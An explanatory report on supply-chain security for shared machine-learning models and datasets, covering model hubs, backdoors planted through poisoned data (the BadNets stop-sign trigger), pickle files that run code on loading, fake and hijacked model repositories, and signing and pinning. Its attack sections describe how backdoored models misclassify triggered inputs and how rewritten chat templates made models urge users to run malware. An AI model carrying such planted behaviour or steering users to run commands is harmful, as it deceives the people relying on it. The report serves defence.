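# Software supply-chain risk from shared AI models and datasets in commercial products

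## Shared models and datasets as parts of a commercial product

Many commercial software products contain a machine-learning model that the seller did not build from scratch. A developer takes a model that someone else has published, trains it further on data that may also come from a stranger, and puts the result into a product as a feature, such as a spam filter. Adapting a model costs a small fraction of what training one costs, but it makes the seller dependent on people it has usually never met. A flaw in the published model or dataset can pass through the product to everyone who buys it, and the seller may not know that the flaw exists. Security specialists treat this as a form of software supply-chain risk, the risk that comes from making a product with parts, tools and services taken from others.

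### Models, datasets and hubs

A dataset is a collection of examples in a form that a program can read. For a spam filter, it might be a table with a hundred thousand emails in one column and the label "spam" or "not spam" in the other. Many of the largest datasets have no labels and contain only text or images that someone gathered from the web.

Training turns such examples into a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, describes a machine-learning model as a structure that converts inputs into outputs using patterns from its training data. In a neural network, the most common kind today, those patterns are stored as numbers called weights. Each layer of the network takes the list of numbers aᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's learned numbers and φ is a fixed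 non-linear function. Training adjusts the learned numbers until the network's outputs on the examples are close to the correct ones.

A developer therefore downloads mostly a long list of numbers. A few small files come with it, containing a configuration that describes the layers, rules for splitting text into pieces, and sometimes program code. The model's serialization format, which is the way it is written to a file, matters for security because some formats allow a file to run code when a program opens it.

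Most developers find these files on a model hub, a public site for publishing and downloading models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face; *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating models and datasets, also lists Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo. Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder with a version history, and usually a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model but is not obliged to do so truthfully. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, put the number of public models on the site at over 2.5 million in February 2026. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page later showed 3,192,960. The site also hosts a million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*. Hugging Face is itself a supplier, and its ownership can change. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for roughly $13 billion,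 according to *AI: Nvidia Buys the 'Home Shelf' of Open AI, Hugging Face* (Parekh, 2026).

### Who stands between the data and the customer

A data publisher collects examples and puts them online. A base-model maker trains a general-purpose model, called the base model, on a lot of data, usually from many publishers. A fine-tuner trains the base model further on a smaller set of data for a particular task, which produces a derivative. Merging several models or compressing one also produces a derivative. A vendor builds the derivative into a product and sells it, and a customer buys or runs it. Upstream means towards the makers of a component, and downstream means towards those who use what others build from it. "Shared component" here means any model or dataset that its maker has published for others to reuse.

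Real chains are less orderly. One company may make the base model, fine-tune it and sell the product, or a fine-tuner may start from another fine-tuner's model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds the operator who runs the finished model in a data centre, and notes that schemes in which every party signs its own contribution quickly become complicated as the number of parties grows. Some fine-tuners publish just a small file of additional weights that works only with a particular base model, so a user has two files from two sources to check.

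A model's lineage is the chain of base models and datasets behind it. Its provenance is the evidence of who made it, from what, and how. A model can have a well-known lineage but very little provenance if everyone accepts the model card's account and nobody can prove it.

A hypothetical vendor sells helpdesk software to 400 customers, who install it on their own servers. The software includes a ticket classifier, a model that reads each incoming support request, assigns it to a team and marks it urgent or routine. The vendor's own engineers took a language model from a hub, fine-tuned it on a shared dataset of labelled support messages, and put the resulting weights in the installer. The customers have never heard of the dataset's publisher or the base model's maker, neither of whom knows the vendor exists.

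### Shipping weights and calling a model over the internet

The helpdesk vendor ships the model's weights, so every customer receives a copy of the model. The vendor could instead have used an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, to send each ticket over the internet to a model that another company runs. What each party can check depends on which method the vendor uses.

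A vendor that holds the weights can scan the file, test the model for as long as it likes and keep the same version for years. It also bears the risk of opening a stranger's file, and if the model turns out to be faulty, it must replace 400 copies. A vendor that uses an API has no file to open, and the provider can repair the model for everybody in one step. But the provider can also change the model without the vendor noticing, and the vendor cannot examine the weights. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this as a blind spot because companies that adopt such services may know little about how the provider built the model, what data it used or how it handles updates. In a survey for the same paper, about 14 of 18 respondents (78%) said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply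 chain, but the sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

In a mixed arrangement, which is easy to overlook, a vendor may download a shared model, run it on its own servers and let customers use it through a web page. This looks like a service to the customer, but the vendor still depends on a file from a hub, and the customer has no copy of the model to check for flaws.

### What SolarWinds and Log4Shell taught

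Software companies depended on third-party components long before they used machine learning, and two incidents did much to shape how they now handle that dependence.

The first began inside a vendor, SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network-management software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes the attack in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). In September 2019, attackers from the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's network and did a dry run with test code. From February 2020, they inserted hidden code into a file used in updates to Orion, the company's monitoring product. SolarWinds released the updates without knowing about the code, and it estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received one. The attackers then chose which of these customers to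 hack. The company put the number at fewer than 100, and the attackers got into nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

The customers had followed the usual security advice to install updates from the official source. Checking the digital signature would not have protected them. A signature proves that a file comes from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since signing, but the attackers made their change before SolarWinds signed and released the file. The change was in the program the company shipped, but not in the source code its developers had written and reviewed.

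Build attestations address that gap. An attestation is a signed statement of the source, system and steps used to produce a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now in version 1.2, grades this evidence for software builds from level 1 to level 3. Higher levels take more work to reach and make the evidence harder to forge. The specification states that it offers no assurance that the developers wrote good code or that the producer is honest, and that a product's level is independent of the level of its components.

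The second incident, Log4Shell, involved no sabotage. Log4j is a free logging tool for Java programs, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a convenience feature from a contributor. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported that the feature let an attacker take control of a system, and someone made the flaw public before a fix was ready. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), found that defenders struggled mainly to locate Log4j, because nobody had a list of its users or of the products that contained it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, but the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

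A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, is meant to let a customer search for a faulty component instead of asking each vendor in turn. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers. Customers also need to know whether a flaw affects the products they use. A public vulnerability notice gives each known flaw a number, and a supplier can then state, in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), whether that flaw affects its own product.

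The remaining common practice is pinning, in which a developer fixes a dependency to one exact version, identified by a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. Pinning prevents the file from being replaced unnoticed, but it also keeps out repairs until someone updates the pin. Prompt updating did the damage in the SolarWinds case, whereas slow updating was the danger after Log4Shell.

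### From packages to models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early paper to point out that models have their own supply chain. It considers a user who downloads a trained model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some target. An attacker who made the model can meet that target and still plant a backdoor, which makes the model answer differently from an honestly trained one only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Ordinary accuracy testing misses the backdoor because the test set contains no triggered inputs.

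Their main demonstration was a detector for US road signs, with a yellow square stuck on a stop sign as the trigger. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. On clean images, the model's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. The team then retrained the detector on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The retrained detector's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared with 70.2% on triggered images for a network retrained from a model without the backdoor. The 25-point fall reported in the paper's abstract came from a version in which the attackers had strengthened the backdoor beforehand, which somewhat reduced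 accuracy on clean images.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models at the time. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, offered 39 models through a wiki that an attacker could edit. Twenty-two entries had no hash. The published hash for one well-known model did not match the file, and nobody had pointed this out in the 24 comments beneath it. The model's author had most likely updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but tampering would have caused the same mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended adopting practices from software security, above all having repositories require digital signatures.

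In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (2025), Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues redrew a standard diagram of the software supply chain, which marks eight places where an attacker can interfere, for openly published models. Three of the eight stayed the same: submitting an unauthorised change, breaking into the source repository and using a compromised dependency. In the others, training replaces the build, the model replaces the package and the hub replaces the package registry. They observed that researchers had studied compromised training data at length and the other points far less. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how flawed models spread, describes hubs as increasingly resembling software package ecosystems.

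Some software supply-chain security tools now cover models as well. There is a specification for signing models, and Nvidia uses it to sign those in its own catalogue. Checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hashes, signatures and pins work on any file, including a model. Practices that rely on inspecting a file's contents are harder to apply to models. One of the principles behind SLSA is to trust code rather than individuals, because "code is static and analyzable". A weight file is static but hard to analyse. A reviewer with enough time can follow a suspicious function in source code line by line, whereas the corresponding behaviour in a model is spread over a great many numbers, each of which also contributes to everything else the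 model does. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) claims that no existing tools reliably detect tampering or backdoors in models. Semgrep sells security tools, and its claim is too broad for tampering, since a hash exposes any change made after publication. The claim is much closer to the truth for anything that happened before publication.

Training data determines what a model will do, whereas an ordinary program is not changed by the data it processes. Whoever can alter the training data can therefore alter the product without touching its code, and an inventory that lists only software packages misses a large part of a model's lineage. Evidence of data integrity is also harder to produce. A matching hash shows that a dataset has not changed since its publisher released it but, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, does not show whether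 it was altered before then. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* adds that there is not yet an efficient way to cryptographically link attestations about training data to the resulting models.

The difference probably matters most to vendors when they have to repair a fault. During the Log4j emergency, defenders who could not upgrade could delete the one file that contained the vulnerable feature and leave the rest of the program alone. Such a fix is seldom possible with a model. Further training can suppress a fault, but it also shifts other weights, so the vendor has to test the whole model again to learn what else has changed. Correcting a base model also does not correct the models derived from it. The helpdesk vendor would have to fine-tune again from the new version, and the resulting classifier would label some tickets differently for reasons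 unrelated to the fault.

### Four kinds of flaw

Flaws in shared components differ in how they get in and what might reveal them. Most fall into four kinds, though one incident can involve more than one kind.

**Code that runs on loading.** An attacker adds code to a model file whose format allows it, or to an accompanying script, and the code runs when someone loads the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes malware that attackers hide in pieces among the weights, where antivirus software may not look, and reassemble later. The model can still give good answers. At the helpdesk vendor, the damage would begin on the engineer's computer, and if the file went into the installer unchanged, it would reach 400 servers that hold support correspondence. This risk is the closest to ordinary malware, and choosing a file format that cannot hold code removes much of it.

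**Planted behaviour** corrupts a model's answers without compromising the computer it runs on. An attacker alters the weights directly, or alters the training data so that the model misbehaves, which is known as poisoning. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, bias it on one category of input, or install a backdoor. In the helpdesk product, a backdoor might cause the model to mark every ticket containing a certain phrase as routine, so that reports of a break-in wait in the wrong queue. Scanning the model file for malicious code would not detect the backdoor, because the file contains no such code.

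**Unintended weaknesses.** Log4Shell came from a feature contributed in good faith, and models have unintentional faults too. A classifier may fail on messages unlike those it was trained on, or on wording crafted to mislead it. Some models also reproduce fragments of their training data when an outsider questions them in certain ways, which matters if the data was confidential. Since many derivatives start from the same base model, an attacker who finds a weakness in one product may be able to exploit it in others.

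**Faulty or unlawful data.** A shared dataset may contain wrong labels or represent only part of the population that the product will serve. If most of the shared support messages came from buyers of consumer electronics, the classifier will send tickets from a hospital among the 400 customers to the wrong teams, even without an attacker. The data may also include material that its publisher had no right to share, such as personal details from real support conversations or copyrighted text. A classifier trained on such data can pass every accuracy and security test and still leave the vendor with a legal problem. Deleting the vendor's copy of the dataset would not remove its influence from the weights on the customers' servers.

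## How one flaw reaches many products

A popular model soon spreads beyond its page on a hub. Developers refer to it by name in their code, bundle it into software that others install, train new models from it and run it behind web pages. A flaw in the model can reach products by any of these routes, and people who use those products often cannot tell which model they depend on.

### Four routes out of a hub

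The most direct route into a product is a reference in its code. A developer writes the model's name, and a library downloads the files when the program runs. Anyone with the source code can find the name, but the usual tools for listing a project's dependencies miss it because they read a file that lists only software packages. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) catalogued 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. They identified software libraries easily from such files, but relied largely on developers' own descriptions to identify models and datasets. Unless the developer pinned the model to a specific version, the name also doesn't show which version the program downloaded. A customer who receives only the finished product usually cannot see the name.

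A developer can also publish the program as a package or a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The image may contain the weights, or only the line of code that downloads them at start-up. Whoever installs it can list the files inside and compare a weight file's hash with the one on the hub. If the packager has converted the weights to another format, the hashes won't match, and the installer must rely on the packager to say where the model came from.

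A derivative is even harder to connect with its base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file has a new hash, and a security warning on the base model's page does not appear on the derivative's page. Hugging Face has a tag for naming the base model, but publishers can leave it out. Whether a derivative inherits a flaw depends on the type of flaw. Malicious code in the base model's file runs on the fine-tuner's computer, but saving the new weights normally creates a file without that code. The derivative may keep the risky file format, and planted behaviour may survive the extra training.

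Users of a hosted application receive only its answers, through a web page or an API, and no files. Hugging Face calls these applications Spaces and publishes the source code of public ones, so users can look up which model an application loads. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replicate, another hosting site, does not make source code public. The paper also warns that a dishonest developer can show clean source code and hide malicious code in the container image that runs.

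Many products combine several routes. For example, the helpdesk vendor's classifier is a derivative model shipped inside an installer, so each of the 400 customers has a weight file whose hash doesn't match any file on the hub.

### Following 16,977 flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar measured all four routes for 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a scanner from Protect AI, a security company that checks files on the site. They took the list from the company's database in January 2026. A flag can mean that the file contains code that runs when the model is loaded, that the model performs unsafe operations in use, or that the network's structure contains a backdoor. The scanner does not look for poisoned training data.

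The team searched GitHub, a site where developers share source code, for the exact name of each model. They also followed the base-model tags on Hugging Face, searched the code of hosted applications, and checked whether the matching GitHub projects also published packages.

| Route | Flagged models found on it | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
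| Package or container image | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivative | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hosted application | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not appear in any project's code. There were few packages, mostly container images, but each can reach many installations that the study could not count.

Inheritance from a base model explains only a few of the flags. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a base model, but only 57 of those named one that was also flagged. Most of the others were probably flagged because their makers saved them in a format that can run code. The count of 57 is uncertain because some base models without a flag may never have been scanned.

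Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers use the flagged models, in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They turned each file into a graph of how values and decisions pass through the program, and an algorithm searched for structures that recur around a model's name. The results fell into four patterns:

- Direct usage: the name goes straight into the function that downloads or loads the model.
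- Local propagation: the program stores the name in a variable and passes the variable to that function.
- Method propagation: the name passes through a function the developer wrote, so the final loading step no longer shows it.
- Condition-guarded propagation: the program downloads or loads the model only in some circumstances, for example if it has no saved copy.

Direct usage and local propagation each appeared in at least 11 software frameworks, and method propagation mainly in two. None of the patterns included a check of a hash, a signature or the publisher's identity. The conditions in the guarded pattern controlled whether a program fetched a model but did not test whether the model was trustworthy. This suggests that developers do not routinely check models, though some may. The algorithm returns only common structures, so it would miss a check that a handful of projects perform,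 and a company may vet models before its programmers write their names into code. Developers who use ordinary packages can run tools that warn them about a version with a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent that warns when a program loads a flagged model.

The researchers also looked for code that would expose a project to the specific problem for which a model was flagged, and found 553 instances. In 272 of them, the code loaded a flagged file with a function that offered no protective setting. In another 261, the developer had omitted an available protective setting or switched it off. Omitting it is not always dangerous, because the library's default may already be safe. Of the 289 flagged models in this part of the study, 237 were flagged for code that runs when the model is loaded and 59 for unsafe operations when the model is used. None was flagged for a backdoor,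 so the results don't show how far planted behaviour spreads.

### One sentiment classifier

The most widely used flagged model, apart from test files, labels text as positive, neutral or negative in several languages. An account called lxyuan published it, and Nguyen and colleagues shorten its name to distilbert-student. According to its page, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, lxyuan trained a small multilingual language model in May 2023 to imitate a larger model from a different account, using text from a shared sentiment dataset. Training took about 33 minutes, and the result agreed with the larger model on 88.29% of the evaluation examples. The training program saved the weights with pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects. A pickle file can run code when a program opens it.

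By the time of the study, 449 GitHub repositories referred to the model in 594 places. One of them, the open-source automation tool activepieces, names the model in its Hugging Face plug-in and publishes container images built from the same source code. Nguyen and colleagues count five repositories whose production images contain the model. Activepieces may be a weaker example than it seems, because its plug-in is written in TypeScript and opening a pickle file normally requires Python. The plug-in more likely sends text to a model on Hugging Face's servers than loads the weights itself.

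Another of the 449 repositories belongs to Spark NLP, a text-processing library with its own model catalogue. One entry, *distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline* (2025), has almost the same name as lxyuan's model but credits a different Hugging Face user, Lyubka, and is downloaded from separate storage. The entry does not explain how the two models are related. A vendor that took the model from this catalogue would not find it by searching its own code for lxyuan's name.

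Other developers had fine-tuned the classifier into 24 derivatives. People had downloaded these 11,925 times, more than half the downloads of all 419 derivatives in the study. Only four of the 24 had moved to Safetensors, a format that cannot hold code. Nobody had scanned most of the 24, though several carried warnings about their pickle files. The classifier was also used in 82 hosted applications, some of which may open the original pickle file on Hugging Face's servers. Nguyen and colleagues call this a plausible risk but report no case of exploitation.

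The model's page weakens the case somewhat, because a copy from December 2024 already listed weights in the Safetensors format. A program that loads those weights never opens the flagged file, and a search for the model's name cannot show which file a program loads. The same copy listed 15 derivatives and 52 applications, and both numbers later rose by more than half.

### What a flag or a reference proves

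A flag often warns about a file format rather than reporting an attack. Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101* defines one category of flag for pickle files whose code looks suspicious but has not been conclusively shown to be malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* likewise notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

False alarms are common. *DITTO* (2026) tested three scanners on harmless models. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 it scanned, and Fickling flagged 99.6%. All three, including Protect AI's open-source ModelScan, flagged every harmless model in a collection that Hugging Face had marked unsafe. Most of these were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of object-detection models that use an ordinary Python function attackers can also use. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the flagged model with the most derivatives (100) is also a YOLO model, so part of the spread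 they measured may come from a false alarm.

JFrog (2025), in an announcement of its own scanner, found that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe on Hugging Face were harmless. JFrog has a commercial interest in finding fault with other scanners, and its list of models differs from Protect AI's. If its rate applied to the 16,977 models, fewer than 700 would be malicious. JFrog also found unsafe models that scanners had passed as safe. One of them downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model when a program opened it. Searching that program's code for the second model's name would find nothing.

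A reference is weak evidence too, because the program may never run the line that contains it. The most frequently referenced flagged model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests, with 976 references in 350 repositories. Some references may also be left over from models that a project no longer uses. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers changed the models in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about a third as often as they changed libraries. They tended to add models without removing old ones, and security was not among the five main reasons they gave for changes. Old references therefore inflate the count, but a project that does use a flawed model is also likely to keep it for a long time.

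The count is also too low because the search covered only public code and missed closed commercial products, private model stores, model names that a program assembles while running, and copies under other names. The number of commercial products that contain a flagged model is unknown. The study is more useful for showing how far a malicious file could spread. A project that loads even a harmless pickle file by name, without pinning its version or using a safe loading setting, would also run whatever the publisher, or someone who had taken over the publisher's account, put there next.

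### Copies of hosted applications

A hosted application has its own code, which spreads separately from the model. Gu, Pu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. All three sites let developers copy an existing application, and on Replicate a developer can do this without realising it. When a developer trains a model with somebody else's training application, Replicate creates a new application under the developer's account and copies the original's source code into it. The team found 1,327 such copies, about 5% of the Replicate applications they collected.

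Researchers found 27 applications with hidden code that appeared to give an outsider control. Some of the code had been there for more than a year, and in at least one case another developer had copied the application with the hidden code in it. A mistake spread more widely when an official Replicate application included a Hugging Face token, which works like a password, in its container image. The same token turned up in the images of 76 other applications.

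Another case shows that the number of copies can exaggerate the danger. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's training application, had 32,678 public copies, all with a default setting that wrote access tokens into logs that other people could read. An attacker could use such a token to take over an application only if its developer had turned on a development mode. Across Hugging Face, 1,807 public applications had that mode on, and 15 of them leaked tokens. The paper reports 23,533 copied applications on Hugging Face in total, fewer than the copies of AutoTrain alone, so the site's records probably miss many copies.

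The largest exposure came from Gradio, an ordinary software library for building web pages around models. In total, 139,475 applications, or 14%, used versions with known flaws that could let an attacker run code. Gu, Pu and colleagues counted old versions and do not claim that every application was exploitable. They also checked some of their automated findings, confirming 83 of 300 suspected cases in which a user's input could run as a command and 94 of 500 suspected leaks of secrets into logs. At those rates, about 400 of the 1,442 suspected command cases and 176 of the 936 suspected leaks they report would be real. They could not examine private applications, which include those that organisations run internally.

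### How concentrated reuse is

The damage from a flaw in a base model depends on how many products descend from it. Ma and colleagues started with the 2,975 models named in the applications they studied and followed fine-tuning links in both directions, which brought the total to 109,211. Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) descended from 161 base models. This method favours large families because one model in use can bring thousands of relatives into the sample, while families that no application uses are left out. The 90.1% figure therefore covers only models in use and their relatives, and the share across the whole hub may differ.

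Most model lineages had no more than two rounds of fine-tuning, although one reached 40. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of adaptation.

Reuse looks much less concentrated among the models that applications load directly. Of the 2,975 models in Ma and colleagues' data, 2,059 appeared in only one application, and the most popular, an image generator called FLUX.1-dev, appeared in only 64. The concentration is further upstream, in the base models from which others are derived, so a vendor or customer that records only the model in each product could conclude that two products are unrelated when their models share a base.

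Datasets are much harder to trace than models. Ma and colleagues found links to other datasets for only 68 of 2,406 datasets, and they blame poor documentation. It is not known whether most models depend on a few datasets, as they do on a few base models.

Download counts are a rough guide to which models matter most. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), automated tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on thousands of machines counts as a single download. The report still found that the counts show the same trends as other available usage data. The counts are also easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues write that lxyuan's classifier had accumulated over 655,000 downloads, but this is probably a monthly figure, because the model's page had shown almost 1.9 million in a single month in 2024.

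### Whether products with the same base fail together

The helpdesk vendor's 400 customers have identical copies of one classifier, so if it misjudges a ticket for one customer, it will normally misjudge the same ticket for all of them. The effect is less obvious when vendors fine-tune the same base model differently.

The most direct evidence comes from images altered to fool classifiers. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of public base models, using four fine-tuning methods and four datasets. They then altered images using only the public base model, without knowing how the target classifier had been fine-tuned. This worked better than a strong method that sends many queries to the target, and nearly as well as having full access to its weights. Keeping the fine-tuning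 secret therefore gives a vendor little protection if an attacker knows the base model. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the paper cites earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular altered image would fool an unseen model. A shared base model makes shared failure more likely, but does not mean that every product will fail on the same input.

Products that share components may also make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the component-sharing hypothesis as the idea that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in support of it. The concern is that the same people lose out everywhere. For example, if many employers screen applications with models built on the same base model, they may all reject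 an applicant whom it misjudges.

Choosing models from different makers does not remove the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which language models from different companies picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. It concludes that provider name and architecture type are poor guides to whether two models will fail independently, and recommends testing the models against each other.

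*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that such tests depend on how much agreement the analyst expects by chance. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the questions. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, this is 68%. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now match on 72.5% of the questions, even though their errors are independent within each half. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 4.5 points for a sign that the models share an origin.

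A customer might buy a second ticket classifier to catch the first one's mistakes. If both vendors started from the same base model, the second may miss many of the same tickets, and a different base model does not guarantee that it will catch them. The customer can learn more by running both products on a set of difficult tickets and counting how many both get wrong.

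## Getting the intended model and loading it safely

The helpdesk vendor's engineers start by downloading a base model from a hub and opening it on their own computer. They may get the wrong model, or files that run a stranger's code as soon as they're opened. Most of the precautions come from ordinary software practice and cost little. The engineers have to combine them, because they can know where a file came from without knowing what it does, and a file that looks harmless may still be the wrong model.

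### Choosing a publisher and checking the name

A search for a well-known model on Hugging Face can return the original, derivatives, converted copies and sometimes fakes. The original maker's account is normally the best place to download from, because there is one fewer party to trust. The safest way to find that account is to follow a link from the maker's website.

A repository's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face, with over 200,000 downloads in a day, when the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it. HiddenLayer mentions this case in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), its report on a different incident.

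In September 2026 an attacker began publishing fakes of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Hugging Face. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Pluto Security, a security company, had traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The attacker presented the fakes as small test versions and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular, qwen2-tiny, came from an account called MENXIANGYU and contained only a script that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency, with no model. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Nobody knows how many servers ran the script, but Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, but another 19 repositories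 appeared within days. One copy of qwen2-tiny was still online when Antipov's article appeared on 31 October.

Anyone who compared the account name with the one on Qwen's own website would have avoided these fakes. The list of files can also reveal a fake. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier fake whose only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte file, far too small to hold a language model. That fake was online for three days and had 108 downloads.

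Checking the name does not reveal whether someone has taken over the account. An attacker who steals a publisher's password or access token can replace a model without changing anything else on the page.

### Abandoned account names

An account name can also pass openly to a new owner. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that still used that name would download the replacement.

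Users of a deleted model will probably notice, because their downloads fail until somebody registers the name. They get no such warning if the author first transferred the model to another account, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If the author later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs download the attacker's files without interruption.

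The problem reached people who had never used Hugging Face directly. The cloud services Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry offered models from the hub in their own catalogues. Unit 42 found models in each catalogue whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, they gained control of the machines running them. On Google's service, they controlled a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. Models with abandoned account names also appeared in Kaggle's catalogue and in thousands of open-source projects.

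These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the code afterwards. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocked those models from being deployed. A vendor can run a similar check by listing every model name in its code and looking up whether each account still exists and whether the name redirects elsewhere. Unit 42 found model names in default settings, comments and example notebooks as well as in the lines that load models.

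### Pinning the version

A developer pins a model on Hugging Face by giving its name and a commit hash, which identifies one version in the model's repository. If an attacker takes over the account and creates a new repository, it won't contain that version, so the download should fail instead of fetching the attacker's files.

Pinning also protects against publishers who upload a harmless version first and a harmful one later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an attacker who published two language models with a malicious Windows program hidden in each file. Nothing in the models started the program. Days later, on 26 November 2026, the attacker rewrote the models' chat templates, which are short scripts that format each conversation before the model reads it. With the new templates, the models generated messages asking users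 to run a command that started the program. A vendor that had pinned the earlier version would still have had the hidden program on its disk, but not the template that led users to run it.

Pinning a version preserves whatever was already wrong with the file, so engineers need to finish their other checks before they choose a version and repeat them whenever they change it. They should also be careful about where they get the hash. If it comes from the same page as the file, a match shows that the file arrived intact, but an attacker who controlled the page could have changed both.

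### What a signature proves

OpenSSF Model Signing is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, for proving who published a model. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it treats all of a model's files as one unit, including weights, configuration and the rules for splitting text. The signing program works as follows:

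1. It computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with the publisher's private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. It stores the list and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

A recipient recomputes the files' hashes, compares them with the publisher's signed list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a listed file since the signing.

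The recipient also has to know which key to expect. Publishers can sign with a company certificate or a key they generated themselves, or they can use Sigstore, a free signing service, to avoid long-lived keys. In the design described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service checks the identity of the developer or training system, issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature in a public log. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. Checking a signature without specifying an expected identity gives the recipient very little protection, because the publisher of a fake Qwen2 could validly sign it under the name MENXIANGYU.

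A valid signature proves where software came from but not that it behaves well, as the SolarWinds attack showed. A publisher can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and still sign it. The signature also doesn't describe how the model was made. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still planned to add information such as the sources of training data.

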